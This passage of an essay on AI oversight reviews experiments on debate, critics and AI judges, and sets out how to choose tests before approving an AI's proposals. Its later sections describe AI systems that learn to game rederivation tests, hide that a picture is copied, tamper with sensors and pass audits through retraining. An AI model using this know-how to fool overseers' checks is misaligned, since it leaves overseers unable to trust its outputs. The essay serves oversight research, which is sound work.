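With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Each debate had one AI arguing for the truth and one for a falsehood, so the judge sided with the right AI 70.1% of the time and the wrong one 29.9%, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.3 for consultancy. At a ratio of 2.3, the judge's siding with an AI raises a 50% prior that the AI is right to 70%, and a 90% prior to 95%.

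Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, while consultancy made them worse. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two set-ups at random. Sixty-eight people took part in the consultancies, and the researchers picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and given well-argued reasons. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better judges with more practice. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, but the gain among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

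A later experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of reusing judges by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. It analysed the judgements of 507 people across five conditions. The questions concerned technologies most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic airliners. People chose between a true statement and a false one, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant. The debaters wrote each round without seeing what the other was writing, so neither could gain by going second.

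Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultant. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy is close enough to 50% that guessing could explain it, and the gap between the two groups' final accuracies could also be chance. The stronger evidence is in how people changed their minds. The published percentages allow the same count for both experiments:

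| Experiment and set-up | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Far fewer judges gave up a right answer in debate than in consultancy, but debate did not correct mistaken judges more often. This is what one would expect if the opponent mainly gives judges a reason to resist a persuasive case for something false.

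Debate still left many people wrong. Among those in the second experiment who started with a false belief about the technology in general, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Confidence was some guide to who was right. Of the people who had read a debate, 61% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. The consultant raised average confidence more than the debate did (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68) but did not improve average accuracy.

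### Earlier experiments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In the first tests with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help participants answer hard questions about a text. Debate later beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from AI judges, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone.

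This history suggests that an opponent helps partly by bringing evidence the judge lacks. The judges of the COVID-19 claims couldn't read the sources either. An overseer who has all the evidence, and time to read it, may gain less from a debate than those judges did.

### Both sides without a contest

A less demanding method is to ask one AI for the best case for each answer. In the exam experiment described earlier, readers' approval of an answer was only slightly better evidence that it was correct when they read these cases than when they read the reasoning trace.

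Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the idea on 192 people, who each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could put questions to an AI, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

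Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. Adopting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%. The arguments did make people defer less to the AI. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds people gave to its answer by about 3 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they hadn't. People who had read both were more accurate when the AI was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. But their probabilities were less accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score.

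Deferring less to an AI helps an overseer when the AI is wrong but can hurt when it is right. If the AI is right 99% of the time, doubting it can help in only 1% of cases and can hurt in the rest. A two-sided explanation is therefore most useful if the overseer can tell which side's points hold up when checked, instead of just becoming less sure.

The opponent can also be allowed to agree with the proposal. In a debate with assigned sides, one AI has to attack the proposal even when it can find nothing wrong, so the fact that it objects is not evidence of a fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a critic that first decided whether a proposed answer was right and then argued for its verdict. Weaker AI models judged the answers, which were computer programs and solutions to visual logic puzzles.

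The critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested. In those three, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the AI that had proposed the answer, and rejected right answers about as often. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Cutting the later rounds left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so one independent critique may help nearly as much as a full debate, at least where the judge can check an objection against the program or the puzzle.

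### When the judge is an AI

Overseers may want an AI to judge debates because human judges are slow. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes each. In that experiment, AI judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, and GPT-4o was about as accurate after a debate as the human judges.

Carro and colleagues found less benefit from debate. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had probably learned many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

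Gemma's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. Llama 3.1, another small model, was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time in the same two orders. Running each debate in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes would be an easy way to detect this.

Adding more judges did not reliably help either. Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a true or false belief about the technology and had panels of them discuss the debate. In panels made of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong one. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it reversed in panels that mixed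 different models and personas, so it is only weak evidence that falsehoods were more persuasive to AI judges. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who consults several judges should therefore collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

### What an opponent can't supply

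An opponent can expose a false premise only if it knows the premise is false. Suppose two AIs debate whether the town should replace its vans or its cars, and both rely on the report that puts every vehicle at 12,000 km a year. On that figure the vans save more fuel, so the AI arguing for the vans should win, and the town will make the wrong choice. The AI arguing for the cars would have gained by giving the true distances, but it didn't know them. This failure is more likely when the debaters are copies of one model, as they were in both experiments with human judges, because copies have learned the same errors. The judge also chooses only between the answers being debated. If the town would save most by replacing its buses, neither AI has a reason to mention them.

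The side that argues better may also be wrong. One of the COVID-19 debates was about the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women once exposed to the virus. The answer key marks this claim as false. The AI arguing that it was false conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first, but argued that women's last longer. The judge went from 53% confident that the claim was false to 78% confident that it was true, complaining that this AI had changed the subject and admitted the point. That verdict was reasonable given what the judge had read, and the answer key may be wrong. If the key is right, the judge chose the wrong answer because the AI defending the right one argued badly. Even a skilled debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, which contains a false step that neither side can find.

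Judges may also follow whichever AI sounds more convincing. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human overseer could easily do the same, and a two-sided transcript would make the resulting approval look more careful than it was.

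Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether people learn anything from a debate beyond who won it. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. For example, someone might read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them, and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners carried passengers would be likely to get the second question right.

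Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers to related questions, but the result can't be distinguished from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction), and the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%. People may have learned something general about supersonic flight or only sided with the better argument on a single question.

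## Which tests to require before approving

An overseer rarely has time to run every test on every proposal. Choosing the tests before reading the AI's explanation is safer, because an overseer who already finds a proposal convincing may see little need to check it.

### A procedure for choosing

Suppose a water company uses an AI to look after its pipes. Its managers could work through five steps:

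1. *State what the approval covers.* It may cover an answer (a leak lies under Mill Lane), a plan (replace 40 valves) or the AI's continued use (let it schedule repairs unattended).
2. *List the faults that would matter.* If the leak is where the AI says it is, the AI's reasons make no difference. An omission could ruin the plan for the valves. Undisclosed reasons matter most for continued use, because they will shape repairs that nobody reviews.
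3. *Choose tests that can expose those faults.*
4. *Fix the pass mark, and decide what will follow a failure.*
5. *Include known wrong cases.* A colleague slips in some proposals that the company already knows to be unsound, and counts how many the managers pass.

The pass mark should reflect what a mistake would cost. Let *B* be the benefit of a sound proposal, *C* the cost of carrying out an unsound one, and *p* the probability that a proposal is sound once it has passed. Approving it pays on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

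*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If an unsound repair costs five times what a sound one gains, *p* has to exceed five sixths, or about 83%.

Managers who haven't decided what to do when a proposal fails a test may simply run the test again. Suppose a test passes 70% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If managers allow three independent attempts and accept a proposal that passes any of them, 97% of sound proposals and 49% of unsound ones will get through, and the ratio will fall to 2.

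A pass rate means little without known wrong cases, which are needed to show what share of faults the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. Suppose 970 of 1,000 proposals pass, and the 30 that fail are all unsound. If the test catches 60% of unsound proposals, there were 50 of them and 20 passed. If it catches 99%, probably none did.

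A handful of known wrong cases is too few to show that a manager reliably rejects them. A manager who rejects 20 out of 20 could still approve up to 14% of such cases in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that 14% down to 5% takes about 60 rejections in a row.

The known wrong cases also need to include faults that can be caught only by comparing a claim with the evidence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 professionals could find faults planted in a data analysis without help from AI. More than half of them caught most of the faults that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis had left out everyone who didn't use the software it was about. But almost nobody caught the faults that required comparing a claim with the evidence. All 20 missed that the analysis reported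 correlations close to zero, such as −0.005, and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean. A company that planted only visible faults would greatly overestimate its managers' ability to catch errors.

### Which test can expose which fault

Following an explanation exposes a false premise if the reader already knows it is false, and a step if it plainly contradicts another. The more demanding tests can expose more:

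| Fault | Rederivation | Behaviour prediction | Consequence prediction | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Only a fresh derivation, because it looks up the facts again | No, because an AI that always relies on the same false premise is easy to predict | Yes, if a forecast event depends on the premise | Yes, if the opponent knows the truth |
| Invalid step | Yes, because the overseer has to produce the step | Rarely, because the AI may make the same mistake every time | Sometimes, but the conclusion may be true anyway | Yes, if the opponent can locate the step |
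| Omitted evidence | Only a fresh derivation that searches more widely than the AI did | No, because the AI may ignore the same evidence every time | Yes, if the missing fact affects a forecast event | Yes, if the opponent has the evidence, because it gains by producing it |
| Undisclosed reason | No, because an argument can hold whatever led the AI to it | Yes, if the stated and hidden reasons lead to different choices in the test | Only if the hidden reason led to a bad choice | Rarely, because the opponent sees the proposal and not what caused it |
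| Late harm | Only if the harm follows from facts already on record | No, because the test concerns the AI's choices and not their effects | Only through an early sign | It can give a warning, but not the probability |

For the leak under Mill Lane, a fresh derivation from the pressure readings might be enough, and digging a hole would show whether the leak is there. The plan for the 40 valves needs both a fresh derivation and some forecasts, since something the AI never mentioned could make it fail. Before letting the AI schedule repairs, the managers should predict its choices in cases where its stated reason and other possible reasons would lead to different choices. If it says it repairs the oldest pipes first, the test should include old pipes in poor districts and newer ones in rich districts.

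None of these tests reliably catches harm that appears late. The managers can limit that harm by approving 40 valves now and reviewing them in a year before approving 400 more.

### An illustrative case

In this example, the AI proposes 100 repairs, of which 80 are sound. Managers who follow its explanations approve 75% of the sound proposals and 54% of the unsound ones. These are the rates for people who read the AI's reasoning in the exam experiment. The managers therefore approve 60 sound proposals and 10.8 unsound ones, so 84.7% of the approved proposals are sound.

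The managers can also try to rederive each proposal. Suppose this test passes 70% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones:

| Tests required | Sound approved | Unsound approved | Share sound | Sound refused | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80.0% | 0 | −20 |
| Following the explanation | 60 | 10.8 | 84.7% | 20 | 6 |
| Rederivation | 56 | 4 | 93.3% | 24 | 36 |
| Both, with independent errors | 42 | 2.16 | 95.1% | 38 | 31.2 |
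| Both, with shared errors | 42 | 6.48 | 86.6% | 38 | 9.6 |

The last column gives each sound repair a value of 1 and each unsound one a cost of 5, and ignores the managers' time.

If the two tests' errors are independent, requiring both gives the highest share of sound proposals among those approved, but the managers then refuse 38 sound proposals. With these figures, requiring both tests is better than rederivation alone only if an unsound repair costs more than 7.6 times what a sound one gains. If it costs less than 1.5 times as much, approving everything is best for the company. Following the explanation is never the best policy by itself, whatever an unsound repair costs.

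In the row with shared errors, 60% of the unsound proposals that passed the first test also pass rederivation, which is more than six proposals. If rederivation passed only 20% of all 20 unsound proposals, no more than four could pass both tests. The discrepancy could arise if the company measured the 20% on faults that were easier to find than the ones that get past its readers. Managers should therefore measure a further test on unsound proposals that have already passed the earlier ones.

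### Why independence matters more than the number of tests

Even if the 20% is accurate, adding a test can make things worse. Suppose the managers find the explanations convincing for all four unsound proposals that pass rederivation. Requiring both tests then rejects 14 more sound proposals than requiring rederivation alone, but no more unsound ones, and the share of approved proposals that are sound falls from 93.3% to 91.3%.

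More tests of the same kind can do more harm. Suppose the 6.48 unsound proposals in the table's last row all depend on a fact that is missing from the AI's premises. Two colleagues each rederive every approved proposal from those premises. Neither can catch the omission, and each gets stuck on 30% of the sound proposals, though not the same 30%. After four tests, about 21 sound proposals and 6.48 unsound ones remain. Only 76% of the approved proposals are sound, compared with 80% when the company approved everything unread.

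*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to methods for keeping AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, all ten will fail 10% of the time, so a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be better.

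Keeping the testers apart doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. The researchers then ran every version on the same million test cases, and two or more versions failed on 1,255 of them. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

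About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would work as well as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The programmers hadn't copied from each other, but they had probably found the same parts of the problem difficult. Knight and Leveson warn that other programs might give different results. They conclude only that the gain from separate versions may be smaller than if the versions failed independently, not that separate versions are useless.

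AI systems share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An overseer who doesn't know which model is best might still prefer the vote, but shouldn't treat 15 agreeing models as 15 independent confirmations.

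This problem may grow as AI improves. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The same concern applies to forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. If three forecasters' errors have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3 of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 85% when *r* is 0.77 and 47% when it is 0.2.

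The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models' reasoning was. Spiro measured each error as the distance between the forecast and what happened, so an event that nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors by this measure. A company that uses one AI to check another should still look for a checker that has different evidence as well as a different supplier. A meter reading that neither AI has seen is more likely to expose a shared mistake than a third AI's opinion would be.

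### What understanding costs

Ma and colleagues' study also shows how much time it can take to understand an AI's work. The participants were 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI agent. The company had once given the same task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information.

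When left to itself, the agent usually made a circular model. For example, it might count people who work few hours as having left, then use their working hours to "predict" who left. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate and still give no information about who will really leave. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a model, 11 had a circular one, and none of the 11 noticed.

Ma and colleagues graded the work for completeness and for validity, which included avoiding this fault. They also sorted the sessions by where each participant's way of working had led:

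| Where the session ended | Sessions | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 7 | 23% | 62% |
| Task completion | 12 | 74% | 52% |

In the remaining session, the participant refused to build anything. Participants who understood more finished far less work, and their work was only somewhat more valid. One data scientist completed only an eighth of the task but could answer every question about the model afterwards, while two designers completed the whole task and could answer none.

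This small study can't show that trying to understand caused the difference, because participants chose how to work and five of the seven who ended up understanding were experts in data science. The time limit also makes the drawback of trying to understand look larger than it might be over a week. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that overseers can understand everything as fast as AI produces it.

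Expertise is also scarce, and it is not enough on its own. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the work to several agents and run out of time to review it. Some novices tried to save effort by having the AI check itself. One had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work, but neither caught the circular model. Participants who started out more comfortable delegating to AI ended up more confident in the result, but their work was no better.

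A company can reduce the time spent on testing by testing only a sample of proposals. If a test takes ten times as long as reading an explanation, applying it to one proposal in ten takes no longer than reading every explanation. Sampling suits managers who are deciding whether to keep using the AI, because they need to know how often it goes wrong. It is less suitable when one bad repair could poison the water supply, because nine proposals in ten go untested.

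### Refusing, trying it out, or asking for a proof

Some useful proposals will be refused because no overseer can pass the test, like the particle accelerator whose physics argument nobody can follow. Accepting that loss is most justified when a single failure would be irreversible, since no benefit from a new water treatment, for example, would make up for poisoning a city. A refused proposal can also be reconsidered once the AI has found a simpler argument or the company's engineers have learned more.

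But refusing proposals can also lead people to evade the tests, on top of losing the proposals' benefits. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what people give up to make a system safe, and they point out that a higher tax gives people more reason to skip the safety measures. In the illustrative case, requiring both tests means refusing almost half of the sound proposals. Managers under pressure may start approving proposals without testing them properly, or the company may lose business to a rival that doesn't test. A more lenient test can therefore be safer if people will carry it out but would evade a strict one.

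The water company could instead rely on outcomes, for example by fitting the new valves in one street and measuring the leaks. Even an expert's judgement often rests on similar plans having worked before. Relying on outcomes is reasonable if the results come quickly, the company can undo the work, and the AI can't affect the measurements.

The network guard that disabled the alarms would fail that last condition. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the search by ARC, a research organisation, for training methods that exploit the difference between sensor readings that look good because all is well and those that look good because someone has tampered with the sensors. Until such methods are reliable, an overseer who relies on outcomes needs a measurement that the AI cannot tamper with, such as an engineer walking down the street to look for water.

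A machine-checked proof can replace understanding of the argument, as the Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. It is the best option when people can state everything they care about as a precise claim. Dung and Mai note that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly to be used. For most plans, then, the company can realistically only refuse or run a trial, and a trial is justified only if the company could tolerate its failure.

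### When a test becomes a reward

The likelihood ratios above apply when the AI isn't learning to pass the tests. Suppose the company now trains its AI by rewarding it whenever a manager rederives a proposal, and the share of its proposals that pass rises from 60% to 70%. At the pass rates in the illustrative case, this would happen if all 100 proposals had become sound. It would also happen if 20 were still unsound and the AI had learned to write those so that 70% of them passed, for instance by choosing premises that lead to the wrong conclusion. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so passing would be no evidence that a proposal was sound. Since the company couldn't tell which of these had happened from the pass rate alone, it could use a test that played no part in the training to find out.

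Rewarding the AI for explaining itself has a similar weakness. If the AI earns a bonus for informative explanations on top of the overseer's rating, as in the scheme described earlier, Saunders expects it to choose actions that are easy to explain, whether or not they are good, or actions that look good but have faults it doesn't explain.

In May 2017, Saunders proposed two changes. The overseer rates the action *before* reading the explanation, but using everything learned from earlier explanations. And the AI earns the bonus only for information that is new to the overseer. Suppose an overseer rates an original picture 6 and a copied one 8, or 1 on realising that it is a copy, and the bonus for an informative explanation is 3. These invented figures give the following rewards:

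| What the AI submits | Original scheme | Saunders's scheme, first time | Saunders's scheme, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original picture | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A copy, with its source hidden | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| A copy, with its source explained | 1 + 3 = 4 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1 |

The AI does best in the original scheme by copying and not saying so. Under Saunders's scheme, it does best by revealing the trick once. The overseer then knows to check for copying, so the AI does best by making original pictures. It gains nothing by saving the trick for later, because training treats each picture as a separate episode.

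This works only if the overseer can learn something general from each explanation. An overseer who learned only that this one picture was a copy would still be fooled by the next copy. Saunders adds that training would be harder, since the AI earns the bonus only once for each kind of explanation, and that an AI may be able to deceive for some time before it can explain how it does so. The scheme doesn't help with deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way. It also rewards the AI most for presenting a deceptive proposal, so the overseer has to score proposals before anyone carries them out.

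Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes a companion proposal that aims to discourage the AI from concealing information. It assumes that someone can specify a set of advice that always includes at least one piece that would let the overseer detect the concealment. This is a strong assumption, because the advice would have to work against tricks that nobody has seen yet.

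Training on a test can still help. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used behaviour prediction as the reward. A model answered questions that contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second AI read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue, and training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. This raised the second AI's score by 35 points on detecting when a cue had influenced an answer. The score combines the share of influenced answers it caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared.

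When the questions changed in more general ways, predictions became only 2 points more accurate. The improvement didn't carry over to cues *against* an answer. An audit limited to the kind of cue used in training would have made the model look far more open about its reasons than it was. The training also rewarded the model only for disclosing a cue's influence, so the model may have deferred to professors as much as before.

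Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict whether an edit to a request would change their own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of cases they hadn't been trained on. But in a comparison of two small models, each could learn to predict the other as accurately as itself, so the skill didn't seem to depend on a model's special knowledge of its own workings. An overseer could therefore have a separate AI make the predictions, since it has less to gain by hiding anything.

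*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some tests are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve, and that whether developers can still measure what they care about depends on what they leave out of training. The water company might train its AI on forecasts of leaks, since it wants better repairs and has meters to score the forecasts. For audits, it should reserve the tests that depend on a manager's judgement, some cases known to be wrong, and some ways of checking for undisclosed reasons.

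How the company responds to a failed audit affects how much a later pass can be trusted. Suppose half of newly trained AIs are trustworthy, and an audit passes 70% of the trustworthy ones and 20% of the untrustworthy ones. If the company discards each AI that fails and trains another from scratch, an AI that passes is 78% likely to be trustworthy, no matter how many failed before it. If the company instead retrains a failed AI until it passes, that figure no longer applies, because the AI may have learned only to pass. Developers who study each failure and adjust the next AI to avoid it are also training on the audit, though more slowly. Auditors can slow this further by reporting only whether the AI passed and by replacing cases the developers have seen.
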